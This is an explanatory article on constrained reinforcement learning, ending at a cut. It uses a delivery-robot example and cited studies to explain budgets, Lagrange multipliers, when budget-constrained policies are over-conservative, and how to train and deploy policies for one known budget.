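# Policies trained to meet every possible budget: why they can be too cautious, and how to deploy them with one budget

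## Budgets, constrained policies and constraint-aware training

A *policy* is a rule that takes the present situation and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A constrained policy must do a task well while keeping some running total, such as damage, energy, money or risk, under a limit. Such policies usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. Over an episode, the system accumulates *reward*, which measures what the designer wants more of, and *cost*, which measures what the designer wants to limit. The *budget* is the largest total cost that the operator or user allows.

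An invented example of a delivery robot illustrates most of the ideas below. An episode is one shift, the reward is the number of parcels the robot delivers, and the cost is the number of near-collisions with pedestrians. The robot can go through the market, where it delivers 10 parcels and has 4 near-collisions, or take the ring road, where it delivers 6 parcels and has 1. The operator allows 2 near-collisions per shift.

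Software agents face the same kind of problem. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language models to carry out requests by writing code over many turns, with a limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), calls to other programs, or turns. The reward is 1 for a completed request and 0 otherwise. After every turn, their system subtracts what the turn used from the remaining budget, and the agent's next input includes both the total and remaining budgets. When calls are limited, an agent that uses one to double-check a file has one fewer left to complete the request.

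### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, and a budget b. In the notation of Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, a policy π has an expected total reward J_R(π) and an expected total cost J_C(π). The problem is then to

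maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

"Expected" means averaged over everything random in the episode, including the policy's random choices. Most papers also discount later rewards and costs by a factor γ per step. The examples here leave out discounting because it doesn't suit a limit on tool calls, where the fiftieth call counts as much as the first.

No policy can meet a budget below 1, since even the ring road averages 1 near-collision per shift. A budget of 4 or more has no effect, because the robot can go through the market every shift. At a budget of 2, the best policy is a mixture that uses the market on one shift in three and the ring road on the rest. That averages (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 near-collisions and (10 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7⅓ parcels, against 6 parcels for a robot that always takes the ring road. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and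 colleagues, 2025) explains that optimal policies in a CMDP are sometimes random because a fixed choice can overshoot a limit that a mixture meets exactly.

### The price of a unit of cost

A common way to train for a budget is to turn the limit into a price. A Lagrangian method picks a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, as if the policy had to pay for each unit of cost out of its reward. After each round it compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

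λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − b)),

where α is a small step size. Overspending raises λ, and leftover budget lowers it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". That is slightly loose, because the policy pays the price on every unit of cost, including the units inside the budget.

In the robot example, suppose λ starts at 1 and α = 0.1. The market is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the ring road 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot chooses the market, exceeds the budget by 2, and λ rises to 1.2. The market is still worth more (5.2 against 4.8), so the robot chooses it again and λ rises to 1.4. Now the ring road is worth more (4.6 against 4.4), so the robot switches to it, comes in one under budget, and λ falls to 1.3. At that value the robot returns to the market, and λ then cycles through 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 indefinitely, with one market shift for every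 two ring-road shifts.

Averaged over the cycle, this is the best policy. The price hovers around 4/3, the value at which the two routes are worth the same. This means that if the operator allows one more near-collision a shift, the robot can deliver 4/3 of a parcel more. The method relies on the fact that CMDPs have a zero duality gap, so the best price recovers exactly the value of the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) relies on the same result. In the example, the penalised reward at λ = 4/3 is 4⅔, and adding the price times the budget, 2⅔, gives the same 7⅓ parcels.

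But the robot never has the best policy at any point in the cycle. An engineer who stops training at the wrong step gets either a robot with 4 near-collisions a shift or one that never goes near the market. Real learners change more gradually than this toy example, but they have the same problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats oscillation as a widely recognised difficulty even for methods with a single multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed a remedy from control engineering, in which the multiplier responds to the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated total.

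### Average, probability and every episode

The condition J_C(π) ≤ b limits an average over runs, so individual runs can still exceed the budget, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. An experimenter can only estimate that average from a finite number of test episodes. The robot's best policy has twice the permitted number of near-collisions on about a third of its shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Limiting the average over trips is not enough for that car, because every trip that exceeds the budget strands the driver.

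There are two stricter kinds of limit. A probabilistic limit caps the chance that an episode overspends, and a per-episode limit requires every episode to comply. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the latter an "almost surely" constraint, meaning that it holds with probability 1. Writing C for the cost of one episode, the robot's options at a budget of 2 are:

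| Limit | Condition | Most shifts allowed through the market | Parcels per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ 2 | 1 in 3 | 7⅓ |
| Probabilistic, 10% | P(C > 2) ≤ 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 6.4 |
| Every episode | C ≤ 2 always | none | 6 |

Although the budget is 2 in every row, the best attainable reward differs by more than one parcel across the rows. So we need to know which kind of limit applies before we can judge whether a policy is too cautious for its budget.

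Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They stress that average and probabilistic limits are not equivalent, although a well-chosen average limit can imply a probabilistic one. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality behind this: the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of steps in unsafe states. A designer who wants the chance below 10% can therefore keep the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.1, but this makes the policy more cautious than the 10% limit requires. If 1 episode in 100 enters an unsafe state and spends ten steps there, the expected number is already 0.1, while the chance of entering an unsafe state is only 1%.

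Some limits apply to each step rather than to a total. A robot arm may break if it exceeds its maximum torque even once, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such limits with a separate safety filter. An episode's budget is looser because the policy can choose when in the episode to use it.

### Live trials and recorded data

A robot in a simulator can learn by interaction. It can try the market, record four near-collisions, and then try something else. Ships in the Singapore Strait can't learn this way because letting them run aground to collect training data would be unacceptable. Brahmanage and Kumar use the strait as their example of *offline* learning, where the training algorithm receives a fixed record of states, actions, rewards, costs and next states, and may not collect any more. In their example, the record comes from ship-tracking data.

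An offline learner has no direct evidence about actions that nobody took. If every captain in the records kept a wide margin, the data cannot show how much time a narrower margin would have saved or how much risk it would have added. Offline methods therefore tend to stay close to recorded behaviour, and Brahmanage and Kumar's algorithm is designed to avoid estimating the value of actions outside the dataset. As a result, a policy may leave some of its budget unused because the records contain no good way to use it.

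### Budgets that change after training

A policy often has to meet a different budget from the one its engineers had in mind. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that should work to different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. They add that stricter limits typically bring more conservative behaviour and lower reward. This is a defect only if the car drives as conservatively on the empty highway as it does in the city. Similarly, a software company might sell a cheap plan with 10 tool calls per request and an expensive one with 50, then change both limits the next quarter. Retraining for each new budget is expensive and slow, and the rules for a deployed model sometimes forbid it, as Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRAM*.

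Engineers have three basic training arrangements to choose from:

- An *unconditioned policy* chooses actions from the state alone, π(a | s). Nobody tells it the budget, so it behaves the same under all of them.
- A *budget-conditioned policy* also receives the budget as an input, π(a | s, b), and can go through the market when b is 4 and round it when b is 1.
- A *fixed-budget policy* comes from training for one budget only.

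A fixed-budget policy usually doesn't receive the budget either. It differs from an unconditioned policy in that it is trained to meet one budget instead of a whole range. An operator with several known budgets can train one such policy for each and switch between them, though Yao and colleagues object that this takes a lot of data. Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of the language model Kimi K3 similarly trained a separate expert for each level of effort, then distilled the experts by training a model to reproduce their behaviour.

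"Meets every budget" means different things depending on whether the policy is given the budget. Yao and colleagues ask for a policy that satisfies the limit for every threshold in a range, but their policy receives the threshold as an input, so each limit applies only to its behaviour under that threshold. A policy that doesn't receive the threshold behaves the same way under all of them, so it must always meet the smallest limit.

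Averaging across budgets can also hide overuse. Suppose half of the company's users are allowed 10 calls per request and half are allowed 50, and training only requires average use to stay below the average allowance of 30. An agent that makes 20 calls on every request meets this requirement, but it exceeds the limit on every request from users who are allowed 10. Lamb and colleagues warn against this pooling, and several of their training objectives track overuse separately for each budget.

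### Two uses of "constraint-aware"

The term "constraint-aware training" has no single agreed meaning. Chehade and colleagues use it for a baseline that they compare with their own method, which reuses old policies without retraining. For the baseline, they train a policy directly on the deployment specification, which requires a simulated robot to reach a given goal while keeping its chance of entering a circular barrier near 10%. They use PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) with an adjustable multiplier. After 750,000 steps, the robot reached the goal in 299 of 300 test episodes and entered the barrier in 24% of them. One training run is too little evidence to judge the method in general, but it shows that training a policy on the true limit does not guarantee that the policy will meet it.

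Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026) use "constraint-aware" in a quite different sense in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*. Their task policy learns from reward alone. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each component of the proposed action by a factor between 0 and 1, which is closer to 0 where other networks predict more future violations. If the regulator were trained only to reduce violations, it could scale every action to zero and the robot would stand still, so they add a penalty that grows without bound as a factor approaches zero. They set the budget to zero throughout, so the policy has no range of budgets to respond to.

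From here on, "constraint-aware training" means any training in which the constraint enters the objective, the policy's input, or both. All three arrangements above qualify, so readers can't tell from the label whether a policy can make use of a generous budget.

### What counts as too cautious

A policy is *over-conservative* if another available policy earns more reward and also meets the budget in force. A policy can leave much of its budget unused without being over-conservative. For example, the robot that always takes the ring road has 1 near-collision a shift against a limit of 2. If the limit applies to the average across shifts, the robot is over-conservative, because the mixed policy also complies and delivers 7⅓ parcels rather than 6. But if every shift must stay within the limit, always taking the ring road is the best policy that complies. Similarly, an agent that finishes a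 request in 3 of its 50 permitted tool calls may just have had an easy request.

A rival policy counts as "available" only if it faces the same kind of limit and has the same information and, in the offline case, the same records. In practice, this usually means training a fixed-budget policy for the budget in question and comparing rewards. Even then, the definition includes some policies that perform badly for reasons other than caution. For example, a robot that has 2 near-collisions a shift and delivers 5 parcels also falls short of a compliant rival, but not because it is too cautious. Showing that caution is to blame requires both the gap in reward and evidence that the policy could have closed it by using more of its budget.

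## What it costs to require one policy to meet every budget

Engineers who do not know which budget will apply can require one policy to meet every plausible budget. If that policy does not receive the budget as an input, it will usually be too cautious, and better training cannot fix this. The size of the resulting performance loss follows from the definitions.

Let B be the set of budgets that might apply and b_min the smallest of them. Write V*(b) for the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most b. An unconditioned policy has a single expected cost J_C(π), whatever the budget, and that number is within every budget in B exactly when it is within the smallest:

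J_C(π) ≤ b for every b in B ⇔ J_C(π) ≤ b_min.

The best reward such a policy can earn is therefore V*(b_min). When the actual budget is b, the best policy for that budget earns V*(b), so the unconditioned policy loses

V*(b) − V*(b_min).

Suppose a second delivery robot works in a town with three routes. The canal path gives 4 parcels a shift and no near-collisions, the back streets give 8 parcels and 1 near-collision, and the high street gives 10 parcels and 3 near-collisions. The operator sets a budget of 0.5, 1 or 3 near-collisions a shift on average, each equally likely, and the robot may mix routes. At a budget of 0.5, it does best by splitting its shifts evenly between the canal path and the back streets, for an average of 6 parcels. At 1 it always takes the back streets and delivers 8, and at 3 it always takes the high street and delivers 10.

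A robot that does not know the budget and must meet all three has to stay at 0.5 near-collisions, so it always delivers 6 parcels. Compared with a robot that knows the budget, it delivers the same number when the budget is 0.5, 2 fewer when it is 1, and 4 fewer when it is 3. How often each budget occurs does not change what the robot does. If the operator set the budget to 0.5 on one shift in a thousand and to 3 on all the others, the robot would still deliver 6 parcels a shift, which is 4 fewer than it could deliver on nearly all of them.

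The same equivalence holds for stricter limits. A cost that never exceeds the smallest budget never exceeds a larger one, and the chance of exceeding the budget never increases as the budget rises. But the argument assumes that the policy has no information about the budget. The self-driving car that Yao and colleagues describe can detect whether it is on an empty highway or in a crowded city, so even a policy that acts on the state alone can drive differently in the two places. Its expected cost is then no longer a single number, so the formula does not apply as it stands.

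### How fast the loss grows

V* never falls as the budget rises, because any policy that complies with a small budget also complies with a larger one. For average limits V* is also concave, so each extra unit of budget raises it by at most as much as the one before. In the three-route town, allowing the first near-collision adds 4 parcels, allowing each of the next two adds 1, and allowing more adds nothing. Concavity also means that each cut in the smallest budget lowers V* by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

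Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the best achievable reward is concave in the budget by mixing policies. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether to run the best policy for one budget or the best policy for another. The expected cost is then at most the midpoint of the two budgets, and the expected reward is the average of the two policies' expected rewards. The best policy for the midpoint budget must earn at least that average. The same argument works for other mixing proportions, which establishes concavity.

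Their proof uses *occupation measures* instead of the coin. A policy's occupation measure is the discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these times, and the average of two policies' occupation measures is always the occupation measure of some policy. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to recover that policy: in each state, it chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the discounted time spent there.

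V* may not be concave when every episode must stay within the budget. Under this requirement, the three-route robot can't use the back streets at all with a budget of 0.5, so it delivers 4 parcels. It delivers 8 with any budget from 1 up to but not including 3. The losses at the three budgets become 0, 4 and 6. V* now rises in steps, and one policy can meet two budgets on the same step, such as 1 and 2, without losing any deliveries.

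For average limits, the Lagrange multiplier gives bounds on the loss. Let λ(b) be the best price at budget b. Because there is no duality gap, every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ V*(b) + λ(b)(J_C(π) − b).

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) derives an inequality of this kind on the way to a convergence result, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the multiplier similarly to track how the optimal reward varies with the budgets. Applying the inequality at b_min to the best policy for b gives an upper bound on the loss. Applying it at b to the best policy for b_min gives a lower one:

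λ(b)(b − b_min) ≤ V*(b) − V*(b_min) ≤ λ(b_min)(b − b_min).

In the example, the curve's slope at a budget of 0.5 is 4 parcels per near-collision. The curve has corners at 1 and 3, so any slope from 1 to 4 is valid at 1, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid at 3. When the actual budget is 1, both bounds can equal the exact loss of 2 parcels. When it is 3, the bounds are 2.5 and 10 at best, and the true loss is 4. The upper bound is loose because it applies the slope of 4 to the whole range from 0.5 to 3, although the curve is that steep only up to 1. An engineer who also solves the problem at a budget of 1 can bound the losses from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 3 separately and recover the exact total, 2 + 2 = 4.

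*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) shows that a fallback policy that stays strictly under budget puts an upper limit on the multiplier. The limit is the performance gap between the best policy and the fallback, divided by the amount of budget the fallback leaves unused. With a budget of 0.5, the canal path delivers 2 fewer parcels than the best policy and leaves the full 0.5 unused, so the multiplier is at most 2/0.5 = 4, which is its true value in this case. If the fallback only just complies, the limit can be too large to be useful.

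In Pandit and colleagues' drone simulation, a supervisor sees the start state and payload before each flight and chooses one of six controllers to bring the drone to a height of 1 metre. The supervisor tries to minimise tracking error, while the budget limits how far the drone rises above that height. Tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable error from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. They computed the optimum for each budget separately, but the formula above implies that a supervisor required to meet every budget in this range without knowing which one applied would have about 2.5 times the necessary error whenever the budget was 2 cm.

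The multipliers apply to a rescaled cost in which one unit is about 20 cm, judging by the margins in the paper. On that scale, the bounds on the extra error are roughly 0.01 and 0.45, and the actual difference is 0.176. The bounds are correct but not very informative, because the multiplier changes about 55-fold across the range. In a second simulation, the supervisor chose thermostat schedules for a building. Cutting the permitted discomfort from 30 to 2 kelvin-hours a day (degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by hours) more than doubled the lowest energy use, from 0.055 to 0.127, but raised the multiplier only from 0.10 to 0.34. The multiplier probably rose less here because 2 kelvin-hours is well above the building's minimum of about 0.01, whereas 0.5 cm is very close to the smallest average overshoot the six controllers allow, about 0.44 cm.

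That minimum also determines whether the problem is feasible. If B contains a drone budget of 0.4 cm, no unconditioned policy meets every budget, even though budgets of 1 and 2 cm can be met. The engineer then has to remove 0.4 cm from B, and the operator has to refuse flights with that budget. A supervisor that ignores overshoot averages about 2.0 cm of it, so if every budget in B is at least that large, the limit doesn't affect performance. The equivalent threshold for the three-route robot is 3 near-collisions.

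### When the policy receives the budget

A budget-conditioned policy can have an expected cost of 0.5 when the budget is 0.5 and 3 when it is 3, so the problem splits into a separate maximisation for each budget b. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem this way, but with the stricter condition that every episode must stay within the budget. One of its examples is an advertising system that must serve advertisers with different budgets as they arrive.

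The three-route robot can now deliver 6, 8 and 10 parcels, an average of 8. The theorem no longer implies any loss, although a trained policy may still fall short of V*(b) because of learning errors. The worst case is 6 parcels with or without the budget input, so a designer who ranks policies by their worst result over B will see no benefit from telling the robot its budget.

Training a separate policy for each budget on a grid also avoids most of the loss. Lin and colleagues object that a fine grid takes a lot of training and a coarse one can't cover all budgets precisely. An operator who rounds down to the nearest trained budget incurs a smaller version of the same loss, with that budget in place of b_min. For example, if the robot has policies for 0.5, 1 and 3 and the budget is 2, it must use the policy for 1 and delivers 8 parcels when 9 were possible.

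### Pooling the limit over budgets

Pooling, as in the earlier example of tool calls, is too lenient instead of too cautious. Here it would only require the robot to average at most (0.5 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.5 near-collisions. A robot that takes the back streets on three shifts in four and the high street on the fourth averages exactly 1.5 near-collisions and delivers 8.5 parcels. It does this under every budget, so it breaks the budgets of 0.5 and 1.

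| Policy | Parcels at 0.5 | Parcels at 1 | Parcels at 3 | Average | Budgets broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned, meets every budget | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | none |
| Budget-conditioned, meets each budget | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | none |
| Pooled limit, averages 1.5 near-collisions | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 and 1 |

The pooled policy earns a higher average reward than the best policy that complies. When V* is concave, it can't earn a lower one, because V* at the average budget is at least as high as the average of V* over the budgets. Giving the robot the budget as an input would not help either. A robot that averages 1, 1 and 2.5 near-collisions under the three budgets also delivers 8.5 parcels and breaks only the strictest budget, but the pooled objective does not score it any higher.

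Pandit and colleagues point out that, by the multiplier inequality, a policy can outperform the best compliant one only by exceeding the budget, and its advantage is at most the multiplier times the excess. When the budget is 0.5, the pooled robot exceeds it by 1 near-collision and delivers 2.5 more parcels than the best compliant policy. The multiplier there is 4, so the advantage could be at most 4 parcels. An evaluator who knows V*(b) and sees a policy beat it by more than sampling error should therefore first check whether the policy exceeded the budget.

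To avoid pooling, Lamb and colleagues give each training budget its own multiplier. The penalty for overspending at a budget is that budget's multiplier divided by the probability of drawing it in training. If a budget is drawn in one episode in ten, the penalty is ten times its multiplier, which corrects for how rarely it comes up. Their limit on the chance of overspending still averages over tasks, so an agent can overspend often on hard requests if it rarely does so on easy ones.

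That freedom can be useful. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) studies systems that choose which measurements to take before making a prediction. It proves that an average budget allows accuracy at least as good as the same budget applied to every prediction. A clinic that pays for all its tests from one fund has no reason to cap each patient's tests, because only the average matters. The robot's operator is in a different position, because avoiding a near-collision on a shift with a generous limit does not protect pedestrians on a shift with a strict one.

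Pooling can also happen over time. Pandit and colleagues describe a learner whose cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the budget. The learner has almost no overspending in total, yet it exceeds the budget in half the rounds. Their algorithm sets the price from current cost estimates instead of accumulated past errors. In the drone and building simulations, its violation, counted only over rounds that exceeded the budget, was 6 to 9 times less than that of two methods that rely on accumulated errors.

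### Several limits at once

When there are several costs, each situation sets a limit on each one. An unconditioned policy must meet the smallest limit on each cost, even if no real situation combines those limits. This can make the task impossible even when each situation is easy on its own.

Suppose the robot's operator also limits late parcels, of which there are 3 a shift on the canal path, 1 on the back streets and none on the high street. The operator allows averages of 0.5 near-collisions and 3 late parcels a shift during school holidays, and 3 near-collisions and 0.5 late parcels in term time. A robot that knows the season can deliver 6 parcels a shift in the holidays and 10 in term time. A robot that doesn't know the season must keep both averages at or below 0.5. It has to take the canal path on at least half its shifts to meet the near-collision limit, but that makes at least 1.5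 parcels late per shift on average, so no policy can meet both sets of limits without knowing the season.

This result has a general version in *robust optimisation*, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that remain valid for all values of uncertain data in a given set. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) explain in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that protecting a fixed decision against a set of scenarios is the same as protecting each constraint against its own worst value in that set, so any link between the constraints makes no difference.

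Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*, quantify this with a small supply chain. A firm moves goods through two centres to two shops at a total cost of 300 per unit. Each shop may need up to 1 unit, but together they never need more than 1.5. If the firm fixes every shipment in advance, it must still provide 1 unit for each shop, at a cost of 600. If it can choose the final leg after it learns the demand, it needs only 1.5 units in the centres, and the worst case costs 450. So with linked limits, information can improve even the worst case, which it could not do for the robot with a single budget. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) likewise reports that treating each constraint separately is always valid for fixed decisions but not, in general, for decisions that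 adapt.

Some links do help a fixed plan. In another version of the supply chain, the second shop always needs at least half a unit more than the first, so the first never needs more than half a unit and the fixed plan also costs 450. By the same reasoning, a link between a robot's limits helps an unconditioned policy only if it raises the smallest value that at least one limit can take.

### When the loss is worth accepting

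Sometimes nobody can tell the policy its budget. For example, when a robot carries unlabelled parcels, there may be no way to tell whether a box contains books or glass, so the limit on shaking is unknown. If broken glass is much worse than a slow delivery, the robot should treat every box as if it contains glass. This reason for caution doesn't apply to the advertising system, because advertisers state their budgets.

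For the three-route operator, meeting every budget is the best choice only if a violation is at least as bad as losing 6 parcels. Suppose the operator considers a shift on which the robot's average number of near-collisions exceeds the budget in force to be as bad as losing K parcels. Staying at 0.5 near-collisions is worth 6 parcels. Moving up to 1 breaks the budget on a third of shifts and is worth 8 − K/3, while moving up to 3 breaks it on two thirds and is worth 10 − 2K/3. All three options are worth 6 when K is 6. If the strictest budget applied on one shift in a hundred, with the other two equally likely, the threshold would be 200 parcels.

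The answer also depends on whether the harm grows with the excess. Going slightly above 0.5 gains 4 parcels per additional near-collision, but it exceeds the budget on a third of shifts when all three budgets are equally likely. The robot should therefore stay at 0.5 only if each near-collision over budget is at least as bad as losing 12 parcels. In general, this threshold is the number of parcels gained per additional near-collision at the smallest budget, divided by the probability of that budget.

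These calculations need probabilities, which the operator may not have. Gorissen and colleagues describe robust optimisation as an approach for this situation because it needs only a set of possible values. In its basic form, it allows no violation for any value in the set. Lin and colleagues argue that a single violation could be catastrophic in safety-critical uses. If so, and if nobody can rule out the strictest budget or observe when it applies, then safety requires accepting the lost reward.

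Even then, the policy may be able to learn the budget partway through. Gorissen and colleagues distinguish "here and now" decisions from "wait and see" decisions, such as a factory's output next month, which can depend on this month's sales. Suppose the three-route robot learns its budget at midday, and half a shift on any route gives half of a full shift's parcels and near-collisions. It can spend the morning on the back streets, with 4 parcels and 0.5 near-collisions, then take the canal path, the back streets or the high street in the afternoon, depending on the budget. It delivers a total of 6, 8 or 9 parcels and stays within budget each time. It averages 7⅔ parcels, compared with 8 for a robot that knows the budget from the start and 6 for one that never learns it.

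The designer can also reconsider which budgets the policy must always meet. Bertsimas and colleagues describe globalised robust optimisation, which enforces the constraints strictly over a normal range of conditions and allows some violation over a wider range. The robot, for example, could always meet budgets of 1 and 3 but exceed the budget by a limited amount on the rare shifts when it is 0.5. It would then deliver 8 parcels a shift instead of 6, and would exceed the budget on those shifts by an average of half a near-collision.

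## Training for one budget that is known in advance

An engineer who knows the deployment budget can train a policy for that budget alone. If the three-route robot will always have a budget of 1 near-collision, it can learn to take the back streets every shift without also learning to meet a budget of 0.5. This removes the loss of having to meet every budget. A fixed-budget policy can still be too cautious, because the training algorithm may not find the best policy the budget allows.

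### A training run, step by step

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, to decide when to ask the user a question before writing a program. Each task is a short programming problem whose description was deliberately made ambiguous or contradictory, or cut off partway. On each turn, the model either asks or submits its program. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has the full description. It also counts the questions, so three questions in one message still count as three. The reward is the fraction of hidden tests that the program passes, the cost is the number of questions, and the budget b limits the average number of questions per problem.

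They trained a separate policy for each of seven budgets between 0 and 2, with a second run at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A run has 80 rounds. In each round the model attempts 32 problems, and the algorithm computes the average number of questions, q̄, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + 0.1(q̄ − b), kept between 0 and 10.

PPO then adjusts the model using the new λ. Before training, the model asked 0.856 questions per problem. With a budget of 0.5, λ rises by about 0.036 per round at that rate, so the penalty for each question keeps growing until the model asks fewer than 0.5 per problem. With a budget of 1.5, the update is negative from the start, and λ stays at 0.

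The results on 417 new problems were:

| Budget | Questions per problem | Tests passed | Multiplier in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.856 | 69.0% | none |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% | settles above 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.782 and 0.719 | 76.1% and 74.8% | settles above 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 77.8% and 76.4% | above 0 at times |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | not limited by the budget | no further gain | 0 throughout |

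At a budget of 0.75, both runs passed more tests than the untrained model while asking fewer questions. The limit doesn't account for all of the gain, since the runs at 1.5 and 2.0 also beat the untrained model and their multiplier never had any effect. Part of the gain came from better code and better questions. When one problem's description broke off after "return the sum of squared", the untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained one asked what the task was.

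Rajput and Vogelstein count both runs with a budget of 0.75 as compliant because neither exceeds it by a statistically significant amount. This test is lenient, since one run averaged 0.782. The other averaged 0.719, but the standard error is about 0.03, so even its true average might be slightly above 0.75. An engineer who has to demonstrate compliance would want a measured average about 0.05 below the budget.

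Training worked less well for the two smallest budgets. At 0.25, the selected version of the model asked 13 questions on the 52 validation problems, exactly 0.25 per problem, but it asked 0.417 per problem on the test set. If question counts vary about as much in both sets, an average over 52 problems has a standard error of about 0.08, and choosing among versions that appear to comply favours those whose validation averages were low by chance. At 0, the model never complied within the 80 rounds. The policies trained for these two budgets also passed fewer tests than the untrained model.

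### What the multiplier reveals

If the multiplier λ stays at 0, the policy has no tendency to exceed the budget, so the budget does not bind. In the coding study, this happened at every budget above 1.0. It also happened with a second limit, of 4 turns per problem, because the average was at most 3.33 in every round. If λ settles at a positive value, the budget is restricting the policy. If λ keeps growing, the policy keeps exceeding the budget despite the growing penalty, and the budget may be unattainable. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) lists the same three cases for a self-driving car, with a separate multiplier for each state, and treats a multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

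But a growing multiplier doesn't prove that a budget is unattainable. With a budget of 0, λ can never fall, because the model can't ask fewer than zero questions. Yet a policy can meet this budget by always submitting a program immediately. The run may have been too short. The training method may also have contributed, since PPO adjusts the wording of the questions directly but adjusts the choice between asking and answering only indirectly, through the parameters they share.

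The meaning of λ's value also depends on how reward and cost are scaled. In the robot examples, λ was measured in parcels per near-collision. Rajput and Vogelstein rescale their reward and cost signals to have the same spread before applying λ, so its value in their runs can't be read as tests passed per question.

### Why training for the right budget can still fail

A multiplier of 0 can also be a sign that training has failed. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) describes a small grid world in which an agent must cross a river at least five squares wide and may spend at most five steps in the water. The best policy is to walk straight across. The paper tests PPO with a multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which keeps each update small and tries to keep its predicted cost within the limit. Both learned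 to stay at the starting square. An untrained agent that wanders into the river usually exceeds five steps long before it reaches the goal, so it incurs the cost before it ever receives the reward. Once it stays on the bank, its cost is 0, and the update rule then lowers λ towards 0 even though the best policy would use the whole budget.

So an engineer who sees λ at 0 should also check the reward. A useful comparison is a policy trained without any limit. If that policy stays within the budget, the budget doesn't bind.

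In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made nearly this comparison with a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a goal. They set the limit close to the average cost of a policy trained without one, so the limit should hardly have mattered. Some of the constrained methods still earned much less reward than the unconstrained policy. A limit can therefore hinder training even if it would barely restrict the finished policy.

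Instability near the limit is another cause of excessive caution. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a penalty that starts abruptly at the limit causes sudden changes in the updates there and produces overly risk-averse policies. Multipliers cause the swings described earlier, and an engineer who may deploy only a compliant version has to pick one from the cautious half of the swing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces these swings with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary multiplier update and the one by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel are special cases of this method.

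### Relaxed limits in training, strict limits at deployment

Exceeding the budget in a simulator harms nobody, so training there can start with a generous limit. Shperberg and colleagues do this in their cost-limit curriculum, which tightens the limit to its deployment value by the end of training. Their fixed schedules follow a linear, cosine or exponential curve. If the limit falls from 25 to 5, its value halfway through training is 15 with the linear schedule, 19.1 with the cosine and 12.6 with the exponential. Both algorithms learned to cross the river under all three schedules.

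The same schedules failed in a second grid, where the agent may enter at most one river square and the best policy is to walk around the water. Agents that started with a generous limit learned to wade across and still did so once the limit became strict. Agents trained on the strict limit from the beginning learned to walk around. Starting with a relaxed limit can therefore produce a policy that breaks the strict limit instead of one that is too cautious.

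To prevent this, Shperberg and colleagues also propose a dynamic schedule:

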